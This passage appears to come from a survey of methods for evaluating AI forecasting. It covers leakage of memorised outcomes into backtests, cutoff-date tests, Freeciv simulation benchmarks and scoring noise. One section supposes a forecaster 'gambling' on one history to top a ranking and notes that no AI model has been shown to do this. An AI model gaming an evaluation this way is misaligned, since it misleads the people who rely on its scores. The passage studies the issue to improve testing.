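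The models still did better on the older questions. The instruction removed 48% of the difference overall, with 91% removed on business questions but only 33% on questions about politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

They also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, which made little difference once the date instruction was in place. Another AI model, GPT-4o, then checked the written reasoning for references to later events and found none in about 98% of it. The forecasts still showed the advantage on older questions, so the absence of such references doesn't prove that a forecast was made without knowledge of the outcome. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It wrote that the historical rate suggested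 10 to 20%, then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire. The lower number may reflect memory or ordinary judgement, and the written reasoning doesn't show which.

The three of the nine models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning had a larger remaining difference in Brier score between older and newer questions than the other six (0.086 against 0.064). Gao and colleagues used a different measure, offering two answers and checking whether the model picked the one that fitted the earlier date. On their altered-event questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 passed about 71%, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, passed only about 14%. A model can become good at picking the fitting answer while its probabilities still move towards the outcome it knows, which may explain why the two studies seem to conflict.

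Some of the 52% may not come from memory. A forecaster who knew nothing after January 2023 would find a question about late 2023 easier than one about mid-2025, because less can change in the shorter time. Li and colleagues checked whether the two groups of questions were equally hard by comparing early human forecasts on Metaculus, which scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. But those forecasters had current news in both cases, so their scores don't rule out this explanation.

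A comparison of two models avoids the problem. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.136 against 0.204. GPT-5.1's training data end in September 2024, while DeepSeek's continue to December 2024 or January 2025 (the paper gives both dates). On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. Its advantage in late 2024 therefore probably came from text it had been instructed to ignore. This is good evidence that the instruction fails, even if the 52% doesn't reliably measure how badly.

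### Checking a forecast claim by claim

Testers can check the reasons a model gives instead of trusting it to follow the instruction. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduces a system for this called TimeSPEC. The model first searches the web with a date filter and writes a draft forecast with its reasons. A supervising step then splits the reasons into single claims and finds the earliest date the public could have known each one. Some claims can be judged by their type alone, without a search. For the others, the supervising step looks up the publication dates of several sources. It treats vague dates strictly, so "2023" counts as 31 December 2023.

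If any claim is too late, the model searches again with different queries and writes a new draft, which goes through the same check. The last step produces the forecast using only the question and the approved claims. In the ceasefire example, "aid agencies opened new camps in May" would fail the check, and "the previous two truces lasted less than three months" would pass.

To measure the remaining leakage, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each claim contributed to a forecast. They removed claims in many combinations, asked the model for a new forecast each time, and averaged the change that each claim made. The leaked share is the late claims' contribution divided by the total for all claims, ignoring whether a claim raised or lowered the forecast. If a late claim contributes 0.1 and two acceptable claims contribute 0.2 and 0.1, the leaked share is 25%.

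They compared four methods on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the cutoffs of all three models tested. Each table cell gives the leaked share, then the Brier score.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Date instruction and self-review | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
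| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

Compared with date-filtered search alone, TimeSPEC worsened the Brier score by 0.015 for Qwen, 0.004 for Kimi and 0.003 for Claude. Accuracy fell more on tasks where later knowledge helps more. In one, Qwen ranked groups of five American stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019, which the pandemic dominated. On a scale where random ordering averages 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, it scored 0.724 with date-filtered search and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. When Qwen estimated basketball players' salaries before their contracts were announced, TimeSPEC raised its average error from 11% to about 31%. On 100 US Supreme Court cases, its Brier score rose only from 0.165 to 0.182, probably because most of the useful evidence, such as earlier rulings, was public before the decision.

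Zhang and colleagues regard these losses as a correction, arguing that the lost accuracy was never genuine. Much of it surely was not, since 73% of the reasoning behind the stock rankings with date-filtered search was leaked. But a strict check also removes some legitimate claims, and the experiments do not show how much of the loss came from this. The stock score of 0.613 may still be too high, since about 12% of the reasoning behind it was leaked and nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen the pandemic.

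Another weakness is that the leaked share measures only what the model writes down. Li and colleagues found that forecasts could benefit from later knowledge even when the written reasons contained none of it. In TimeSPEC, the prompt for the final forecast contains only approved claims, but the model making the forecast still has its memory. A model that knows the ceasefire collapsed could also cite only the February reports that pointed to a collapse, and each would pass the check.

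### Models trained only on older text

A surer way to keep an outcome out of a model is to train it only on text from before the information date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, each with a cutoff in a different year from 2013 to 2024. For the later stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, they based each model's examples on documents from its own year. Tests of how well each model predicted text from different years confirmed that its knowledge stopped at its cutoff.

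The models have 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 35 billion for Qwen3.5-35B in the table above. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They perform about as well as other open models of their size, so they are less capable mainly because they are small, and few groups can afford to train a large model again for every date.

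*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (July 2026) describes date-limited models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Their common-sense reasoning and language comprehension approach those of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in early 2023. This is a clear improvement, but the models are still years behind the systems whose forecasting ability people most want to know. Forecasting can also involve harder tasks than the ones compared, such as weighing conflicting reports about a ceasefire.

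The date would also be a problem for the ceasefire team, because training data that runs to the end of 2024 includes the collapse. The team would have to use the model whose data stops at the end of 2023 and supply the news from January and February separately. The score would measure that small model's ability and be little guide to a larger one's. Date-limited models are more useful for measuring leaks. When Yan and colleagues predicted stock returns from news headlines, models whose training covered the period being predicted gained an extra 0.264 percentage points of return per standard deviation.

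### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

If testers can't remove a large model's memory, they can try to measure its effect. They usually compare the model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved afterward. A model that does much better on the earlier questions appears to have memorized the answers.

Zhang and Stadie argue that this check cannot work, because a model also forecasts better near its cutoff for legitimate reasons. Its training data include a lot about recent years, and its background information becomes outdated after the cutoff. A model whose training ended in December 2024 has information on who led the rebels that month, but they may have a new leader by 2026. It would forecast 2026 events less accurately even if it had never memorized an outcome.

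Their proof treats the measured score before the cutoff as the honest score minus the gain from leaks. Testers see the honest score directly only after the cutoff, when there are no leaks, so they can't tell how much leaks contributed to an earlier score. Suppose a model averages 0.15 on older questions and 0.21 on newer ones. If its honest score on the older questions would also have been 0.21, leaks explain the whole difference of 0.06. If it would have been 0.15 because the model's knowledge was fresher, leaks contributed nothing. If the older questions were harder for the model, its honest score could even have been 0.30, and leaks would then account for 0.15, more than twice the visible difference.

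Since the worst possible Brier score is 1, these results are compatible with any gain from 0 to 0.85. More questions would make the 0.15 more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out a gain from already knowing the outcomes.

To show that the problem arises in practice, Zhang and Stadie ran the check on questions that could not have leaked. They took questions from ForecastBench, a public test that draws on forecasting sites and prediction markets, and kept only those that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. They measured how far each model beat the crowd's forecast in Brier score, then compared the earlier half of the period with the later half. Four of the five flagship models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5) failed the check. Their advantage over the crowd was 0.044 to 0.061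 greater on the earlier questions, which an auditor would normally read as a sign of leakage. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a difference of only 0.017, which could be chance.

MiniMax-M3 also had the latest cutoff, and so the shortest test period. When the researchers limited all five models to questions from March to July 2026, every difference shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. They conclude that the earlier differences came from the unequal lengths of the test periods, and that the stated cutoffs are sound.

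The second conclusion is weaker than the first. If GPT-5's training data had run a few months past its stated cutoff of September 2024, the shorter period would also have excluded any leaked questions, and the difference would have shrunk in the same way. The experiment therefore does not fully rule out understated cutoffs, but the mathematical argument does not depend on it.

### How much a leak improves a score

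The formula used earlier for partial memory follows from one assumption. Let *h* be the honest forecast, *Y* the outcome (1 or 0), and *w* the fraction of the way that leaked information pulls the forecast towards the outcome. The model's actual forecast is then

*P* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wY*.

Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *Y*), so the leak shrinks the error by the factor 1 − *w*. The Brier score is the square of the error, so it shrinks by (1 − *w*)². The gain is what has disappeared:

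leakage gain = honest Brier score × [1 − (1 − *w*)²] = honest Brier score × *w*(2 − *w*).

Suppose that the honest forecast is 0.6, the event happens, and *w* is 0.5. The forecast moves halfway from 0.6 to 1, which is 0.8. The score improves from (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. This gain of 0.12 is three quarters of the 0.16 that a perfect memory would have produced, because halving the error divides its square by four.

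Leaks help most on surprising events. With the same *w* of 0.5, a model that would have given only 10% to an event that happened without the leak gains about 0.61. A tester who knows only that a model has seen 5% of the outcomes in a test can't tell how much the leak has improved its score, because the effect depends on whether those outcomes were surprising.

### Two ways to estimate the gain

Zhang and Stadie's proof shows that testers need some information from outside the backtest, and they propose two sources of it.

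Testers can estimate how much leaks improve a model's scores by comparing questions that resolved shortly before its cutoff date with questions that resolved shortly after. Memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, while the model's honest ability should change gradually over time. If the average Brier score jumps from 0.17 to 0.22 at the cutoff, the estimated gain from leaks near that date is 0.05. This assumes that the date is right and that nothing else, such as the kind of question, changes abruptly there. The comparison also reveals little about questions from years earlier, unless testers assume how honest ability changes over the whole period.

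The jump can also be too small. Few training documents may cover outcomes from the last weeks before the cutoff, because the developer had little time to collect them. Some events just after the cutoff, such as an election with one-sided polls, were almost certain beforehand, so the model predicts them well without any leak.

The other source is a control, a second model that has not seen any of the outcomes. If fresher knowledge or easier questions improve scores in the earlier period, they should improve the control's scores too. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.21 after it, while the control's worsens from 0.20 to 0.24 over the same questions. The control's change of 0.04 cannot come from a leak, so subtracting it from the tested model's change of 0.06 leaves 0.02 as the estimated gain from the leak. Adding 0.02 to 0.15 gives the tested model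 a corrected score of 0.17 on the earlier questions.

The control model can score worse overall, as long as its scores would change by the same amount as the tested model's if there were no leak. A much weaker model often fails this condition because it makes poor use of new knowledge, so its scores barely change. The method then wrongly counts the better model's legitimate advantage as a leak. This makes small date-limited models risky controls, even though they certainly weren't trained on the outcomes.

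### Testing the estimates on planted leaks

Nobody knows the size of the leaks in a commercial model, so Zhang and Stadie created their own. They continued training two copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens. This text included invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions that had resolved before an artificial cutoff in April 2026. The researchers trained one copy on articles that stated the outcomes, and the other on the same articles with the outcomes removed, leaving only the background. They randomly assigned each question's articles to appear 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times.

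The first copy's Brier score improved relative to the other copy's by about 0.01 with a single appearance, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. On questions without articles, the two copies scored almost the same. Very little text is enough to produce a measurable leak, at least when it appears late in training.

The formula was fairly accurate. Zhang and Stadie estimated *w* from how far the probabilities had moved, and used it to predict the gain for easy and hard questions. As predicted, the gain grew with difficulty. At 64 appearances, it was 0.010 in the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 in the hardest fifth. But in the hardest third, the predicted gain was 0.185 and the actual gain was 0.112. The model made less use of outcomes to which it had given a low probability, so a single value of *w* overestimates the gain on questions with the most surprising outcomes.

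The jump also appeared at the cutoff as expected, measuring 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for the other copy, with no sign of one at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. However, the true average gain per question was only 0.024, less than half the jump. Most of the planted outcomes (83%) were "no", and the first copy had learned to lean towards "no" on every question. This barely hurt its scores before the cutoff, where few answers were "yes", but it hurt them more afterwards, where over a third were. Part of the jump therefore came from worse forecasts after the cutoff, so Zhang and Stadie treat a jump in a real model as a sign of contamination and do not subtract it from the score.

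### What the estimates show for frontier models

Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump on ForecastBench questions at the stated cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. They separately compared five models, including Qwen3.5-35B, with GPT-5 as the control. Qwen's advantage on older questions shrank from 0.060 to 0.020, and the remaining advantage could be chance. None of the other four models showed a significant gain. With the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control instead, Qwen's estimate rose back to 0.055, as expected with a control that is too weak.

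These results do not rule out leaks. The comparisons could reliably detect only gains of about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. A leak that added 0.04 would probably go undetected, although it could easily reverse the ranking of two good forecasters. Qwen's developer also gives its cutoff only as 2026. The researchers split the questions at July 2025, but the model could have seen outcomes from both before and after that date, so a leak that helped equally in both periods would not show up.

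The methods do find contamination where other evidence points to it. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with known publication dates, GPT-4o's success rate on problems published before its cutoff was about 9 percentage points higher than expected from the controls, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points higher. Each difference appeared at the model's own cutoff and not at the other dates tested.

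Zhang and Stadie did find a jump for GPT-5.5 when they used a more sensitive comparison. They compared its backtest forecasts with those that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, had submitted to ForecastBench before the events happened. Those earlier forecasts cannot contain leaks. GPT-5.5's advantage over them was 0.078 greater just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

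The comparison with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave only 0.034 for the same model and date. Both controls have January 2026 cutoffs, so they may have memorized some of the same outcomes, which would hide part of GPT-5.5's gain. The larger figure is reasonable evidence of a leak but only a rough estimate of its size, because it rests on just 60 questions from before the cutoff and the same method produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff. The timing of the jump also fits GPT-5.5's stated cutoff, which is mildly reassuring for the model's results in FutureSim, where the replayed news begins in late December 2025.

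## Simulated worlds that can be run forward many times

ForecastBench-Sim, the Freeciv benchmark introduced earlier, avoids memorized answers by using games that had not been played when the model's training ended. Lee and colleagues generate these games by letting computer-controlled civilizations play against each other. A model's training data may include a lot about Freeciv from manuals and forums, but this provides ordinary background knowledge, like a diplomat's knowledge of earlier ceasefires. If the published games later enter a model's training data, the researchers can generate new ones by changing the seed, the number that fixes a game's sequence of random events.

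The documents describing an invented world can still leak answers. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger Freeciv test with 475 worlds. Some of its questions are about hidden personality traits, such as which civilization is the most aggressive. The reports normally list each civilization's current plans, including its readiness for war. These plans could reveal the trait, so the researchers left them out for those questions. The researchers also tell forecasters how often each kind of event occurred in the benchmark's own worlds, and that figure includes the outcome being forecast. This leak is tiny, because each figure covers at least 200 cases, so a single outcome can shift it by at most half a percentage point.

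### From turn 60 to turn 270

One of the eleven worlds in ForecastBench-Sim has five civilizations. At turn 60, the Komi lead with 19 cities and 261 gold, and two of their rivals hold no territory. The forecaster reads the world report and answers questions such as whether the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The program plays out the rest of the game, keeps the later turns hidden, and uses them to score the answers.

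Lee and colleagues wrote 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about amounts, such as how much gold a civilization will have. Both sets cover seven dates spaced 30 turns apart. Another 727 questions are the reading checks about turn 60.

The benchmark uses the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. For questions about an amount, the forecaster gives five values that it expects the true figure to fall below with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The benchmark scores these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold (more than one city, more than two, and so on). Lower is better for both scores. If a forecaster is certain of a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error. The benchmark divides the CRPS by a fixed range (40 for cities, 60 for technologies and 2,000 for gold) to put the questions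 on a common scale. A forecaster who is certain of 25 cities when the answer is 19 therefore scores 6/40, or 0.15.

Lee and colleagues report detailed results for nine models, all of which did almost perfectly on the reading checks, so they could extract the facts from the report. Their average Brier scores on the forecasting questions ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions about amounts, the scores ranged from 0.283 for o3, an OpenAI model, to 0.590 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

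A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The nine models averaged 0.205 for turn 90, which is better, but 0.287 for turn 210 and 0.264 for turn 270, which are worse. Their average error on amounts rose steadily from 0.134 to 0.639. The models could use the report to forecast over short periods, but they were overconfident over long ones.

People did not clearly do better. In a small pilot, ten participants answered 24 questions about amounts in two worlds by dividing their probability among five ranges. Individually they averaged 0.171, and their combined forecasts averaged 0.154. Spreading the probability evenly over the ranges would have scored 0.152. With so few people and questions, the pilot shows only that people can attempt the task, and does not provide a human standard for the models.

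### Why one outcome is a poor target

Even a perfect forecaster would get some bad scores in such a test, because each question has only one outcome and chance helps to decide it. Suppose that an event has a true probability *q* and a forecaster states *p*. The event happens with probability *q*, giving a Brier score of (1 − *p*)², and otherwise the score is *p*². The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

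The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second term comes from chance, so greater skill can't remove it.

Suppose the ceasefire has a 70% chance of holding. An honest analyst who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. An overconfident analyst who says 100% has an expected score of 0.3² + 0.21, or 0.30. The honest analyst does better on average. But if they are scored on a single world, the overconfident analyst wins 70% of the time, because when the ceasefire holds, the overconfident analyst scores a perfect 0 and the honest one scores 0.09.

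Asking more questions solves this problem if their outcomes are independent. With ten unrelated ceasefires, each with a 70% chance of holding, the overconfident analyst wins only if at least nine hold, which happens about 15% of the time. With a hundred such ceasefires, that analyst almost never wins.

The chance term also makes averages hard to interpret when a test mixes different kinds of event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 questions about events with a 50% probability and 50 about events with a 5% probability. One forecaster predicts perfectly which rare events will happen but gives 50% for all the others, and averages 0.125. Another gives 5% for every rare event but lowers its score on the 50% events from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second ranks higher because its average is lower, although a government worried about rare disasters might prefer the first.

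### Gambling on one history

Real questions are seldom independent, because one event can affect the answers to many of them. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both possible winners and averages the two. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain. If the guess is right, the gambler does very well on the whole set, and adding more questions about 2025 increases the gambler's lead over the honest forecaster.

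Paleka and colleagues use coins to show that an honest forecaster may never win such a contest. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, every later toss uses a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. If it lands tails, every later toss uses one that lands heads one third of the time. One forecaster always puts the chance of heads at two thirds, another always puts it at one third, and an honest one, who does not know which coin is in use, always puts it at one half. The table gives their expected Brier scores. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic score, which produces the same order.

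| Forecast | Coin favours heads | Coin favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Always 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Always 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but comes second whichever coin is used. Over a long series of tosses, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly win.

The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest described gambling like this, choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was correct. Nobody has shown that AI models do it, and Paleka and colleagues note that current models may not be consistent enough to apply one guess across many questions. But a ranking can reward lucky guesses even without deliberate gambling. If a tester compares thirty models, some will lean towards one election result and some towards the other, and the top model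 is likely to be one whose lean happened to be right.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, each with its own information date, so that the outcome of any one election is uncertain in only one of them. That is difficult with real events. FutureSim, for example, replays a single three-month stretch of history. Simulated worlds make it easier, but ForecastBench-Sim draws its thousands of questions from only eleven worlds, with more than 400 yes-or-no questions per world. The questions offer less variety than their number suggests, because a single event, such as the Komi empire collapsing at turn 100, can change the answers to many of them together.

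### Running the same start many times

Lee and colleagues propose, as future work, playing out the same saved game many times with different seeds. A tester could then compare a forecast with the share of runs in which the event happened. ForecastBench-Sim currently scores each forecast against the outcome of a single run.

Running a simulated world 100 times would remove most of the luck from an estimate of an event's probability. If the event's true probability is *q*, the share of *N* runs in which it happens has a standard error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*N*). For *q* = 0.7 and *N* = 100, this is 4.6 percentage points, so the observed share will fall between about 61% and 79% in 95% of such experiments. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

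The chance term in the expected score also shrinks by a factor of *N*, from 0.21 to 0.0021. The analyst who says 100% now beats the one who says 70% only if the ceasefire holds in more than 85 of the 100 runs, which happens less than once in a thousand experiments. Smaller mistakes are harder to detect, since an analyst who says 80% would still beat the one who says 70% about 11% of the time. Rare events also need more runs, because an event with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

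Running a saved state many times averages out the luck of later events, but the forecaster still doesn't know the hidden facts in that state. Suppose a ceasefire has a 20% chance of holding if the rebels have secretly restocked their ammunition and a 90% chance if they have not, and the briefing leaves both equally likely. The best possible forecast from the briefing is 55%. But the saved state fixes whether the rebels have restocked, so over a thousand runs the ceasefire will hold in either about 20% or about 90% of them, and the best forecast will appear to be wrong by about 35 points. To measine what someone could have known from the briefing, the team also has to vary whether the rebels have restocked from run to run, using the probabilities the briefing implies.

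Li, Yu and colleagues estimated how much of a Freeciv game is predictable. They chose 92 points in their games and reran the game from each one eight times with new random seeds, which, with an earlier rerun, gave them nine possible futures per point. They then estimated how well a forecaster could predict future amounts if it knew the complete saved state and the rules but not later random events. On a scale where extending recent trends scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 1, this forecaster would score about 0.68, so chance accounts for roughly a third of the error in trend forecasts. The best language model in the main comparison, GLM-5.3, scored 0.37.

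Some of the gap between 0.37 and 0.68 comes from information the models lacked, since their reports leave out part of the saved state. Nine runs are too few to judge a single forecast, because the standard error for an event with a 70% probability would be about 15 percentage points. The researchers used the runs only for averages over many questions, and scored the models against one outcome per question.

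### Changing one thing in a saved game

Lee and colleagues also scored forecasts about altered copies of a saved game. In one trial they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold. Forecasters read the usual report and predicted the future twice, before and after reading a description of the change.

The researchers call their measure intervention gain. It takes both forecasts and scores them against what happened in the changed world. If the first forecast is *b*, the second is *c*, and the outcome in the changed world is *Y*′, the gain in Brier score is

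(*b* − *Y*′)² − (*c* − *Y*′)².

A positive gain means the description moved the forecast closer to what happened in the changed world. All nine models had positive average gains, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

However, the formula does not include what happened in the unchanged world, so it cannot show whether a model predicted the effect of the change. Suppose a model gives the ceasefire a 40% chance of holding, then raises this to 60% when told that foreign monitors will arrive. If the ceasefire holds with monitors, the gain is 0.36 − 0.16, or 0.20. If it also held in the run without them, the monitors made no difference in this pair of runs, but the model still gets credit for raising its forecast.

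Lee and colleagues also checked whether models were responding to the change itself or just to a question that began with "if". When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 an empty condition that changed nothing, its Brier score was 0.165, close to the 0.169 it got with no condition. With the actual condition, a switch to a republic, its score was 0.360. The model was therefore reacting to the content of the change, but not necessarily correctly, since 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

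CivWorldBench compares the effect a model predicts for a change with the actual difference between changed and unchanged copies of the same game. From each suitable saved game, the researchers ran four copies: one unchanged, a second unchanged copy as a check, one with a real change, and one with a placebo, a similar change that should have little or no relevant effect. For example, the real change might raise a civilization's aggression by 90 points and the placebo by 3. The score is 1 for predicting every effect exactly and 0 for predicting no effect. If a change adds four cities and the model predicts that it will add ten, the error of six is larger than the effect, and the score is 1 − 6/4, or −0.5.

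By this measure, all eleven models in the main comparison would have scored better by predicting no effect. Nine scored below −0.3, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Most predicted the direction of an effect correctly more often than chance, but they greatly misjudged its size. They also tended to change their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real change. Opus 4.5 had ignored an empty condition, but that is easier than recognizing that a real change is too small to matter.

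The difference between two single runs is a noisy measure of a change's effect. Changing a saved game can alter how many random numbers the program uses, so later random events turn out differently even when the change has no bearing on them. In CivWorldBench, games given a placebo (a trivial change) diverged from their unchanged copies by an average of 0.116 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.259 for games restarted with a new seed. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of measurements, but it suggests that even a placebo can make two runs differ substantially.

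The ceasefire team would therefore have to run each version many times. If monitors raise the chance of peace from 60% to 70%, 100 runs with monitors and 100 without would give a standard error of 6.7 points on the ten-point difference, too large to establish that the monitors helped. With 500 runs of each, it falls to 3 points.

### Randomness and doubt about the rules

Researchers who train AI agents on video games learned early that when a game has no randomness, an agent can do well by memorizing moves instead of developing skill. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, originally had no randomness, so the same moves always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) examines a program called the Brute, which exploited this by searching for a good sequence of moves and repeating it. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had beaten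 the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The paper's remedy is a rule called sticky actions. At each step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the player's previous move instead of using the new one. A memorized sequence soon stops matching the events on the screen, but a player who watches them can adjust. In *Asterix*, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308, while the score of DQN, a method that learns to respond to the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

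Sticky actions became a common standard, but they did not teach agents to cope with changed rules. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained with the 25% rule on altered versions of their games, most of which were easier than the originals. In the tennis game *Pong*, the computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down. Agents had learned to judge the ball's position from the opponent's, and they played worse when the opponent stood still after hitting the ball. Across 17 games, every type of agent lost a significant part of its score on the altered versions. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes adapted far better. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already found strong overfitting in three other game environments.

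Forecasts from simulated worlds have a similar limitation, because a new seed changes the random draws but every run follows the same rules. If only accidents can end the truce, ten thousand runs at the earlier rate of 1% a day will put the chance of 90 days of peace very close to 40%. That precision is misleading if the team does not know the accident rate, since more runs at 1% cannot show whether the rate is wrong. The chance would be 84% at a rate of 0.2% and 6% at a rate of 3%.

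Freeciv shows how a rule can settle a question unintentionally. Li, Yu and colleagues found that wars between the standard computer players rarely ended, and that several of the players' supposed personality traits had little or no effect on their behaviour. A forecaster asked about peace in that version could usually answer "no" whatever the circumstances, because the program largely predetermined the outcome. Repeated runs would have reinforced the wrong impression that peace is nearly impossible. The researchers modified the program so that the traits affected behaviour, civilizations were at peace when they first met, and wars could end in ceasefires. These changes made the questions more open, but the new thresholds for war and peace are also the designers' choices.

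One response is to run the simulation under several sets of rules. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) called this exploratory modelling. The analyst runs many models that are consistent with the available evidence and looks for conclusions that hold across them, rather than trusting the prediction of a single best model. Robert Lempert and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed this approach into robust decision making. Analysts use it to find policies that work acceptably under many assumptions, and to find the assumptions under which each policy fails.

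Suppose the ceasefire team has two theories about why truces collapse. Under the accident theory, there is a 1% chance of a deadly accident each day and a 10% chance that the rebels launch a planned attack at some point in the 90 days. Under the attack theory, the daily chance of an accident is only 0.1%, but the chance of a planned attack is 60%. Both theories give the truce about a 37% chance of holding if nobody intervenes, so the team could not use a record of how often past truces held to choose between them.

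The mediator can send monitors, who halve the risk of accidents, or offer political concessions, which halve the risk of an attack. A package of fewer monitors and smaller concessions reduces each risk by a quarter. The table shows the chance of 90 days of peace.

| Policy | Accident theory | Attack theory |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36% | 37% |
| Monitors | 57% | 38% |
| Concessions | 38% | 64% |
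| Combined package | 47% | 51% |

A team that built only the accident theory into its simulation would recommend monitors, and its runs would appear to confirm the choice. If the attack theory is correct, the monitors would achieve almost nothing. The combined package is never the best policy, but it works moderately well under both theories. A team that thought the two theories equally likely and cared only about the average would choose concessions (51%) over the package (49%). Showing the results for each theory separately lets the mediator see the risk in that choice.

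Varying the rules reduces the influence of any one theory, but the team still shapes the results by deciding which theories to include and how far to vary each number. If a foreign government is secretly paying the rebels to fight and neither theory allows for this, both columns of the table could be wrong.

CivWorldBench varies some of the rules in 250 of its worlds by changing the map size, the number of civilizations, the strength of the computer players, and the ranges of hidden settings such as the frequency of disasters. About half of these worlds also use a different set of units, buildings and technologies. Claude Opus 5 predicted amounts as well as in the standard worlds, at 0.33 on the trend scale, while Gemma 4 31B dropped from 0.21 to 0.13. But all the worlds run on the same program with the same kind of computer player, so they are variations on one theory of how civilizations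 behave.

### Whether skill in the game carries over

Transfer would be most directly supported if models that forecast well in the game also forecast real events well. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' Brier scores in ForecastBench-Sim with their scores on real questions from ForecastBench. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the same order in both tests and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but 0.17 for forecasts 150 turns ahead.

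A moderate correlation could arise simply because stronger models do better at most things. In the same study, game scores correlated slightly more strongly (0.48) with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests unrelated to forecasting.

Li, Yu and colleagues report higher correlations, between 0.79 and 0.95, with four rankings of real-world forecasting. They argue that their benchmark can substitute for real-world tests, partly because its scores correlate less closely (0.76) with a general index of AI ability. A more useful comparison is whether the game predicts real-world forecasting better than the general index does. On the same models, they found that the general index correlated more strongly with three of the four rankings (0.99 against the game's 0.95 for Metaculus's ranking, for example). The game did better on the fourth, but that comparison included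 only three models, and none of the four main correlations used more than six. These results are consistent with forecasting skill carrying over from the game to real events, but general ability explains them about as well.

Better evidence comes from a specific mistake that models make both in the game and on real data. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave 28 models the ForecastBench-Sim questions about amounts. More capable models were more accurate 30 turns ahead (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate 210 turns ahead (−0.42). When a civilization was growing quickly, the stronger models raised their estimates of how large it might become, and these estimates were far too high in the many games where growth then stopped or reversed. Yes-or-no questions with a single threshold did not show the problem, because a forecaster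 who wrongly predicts that a treasury will exceed 500 gold gets the same score whether it expected 600 or 60,000.

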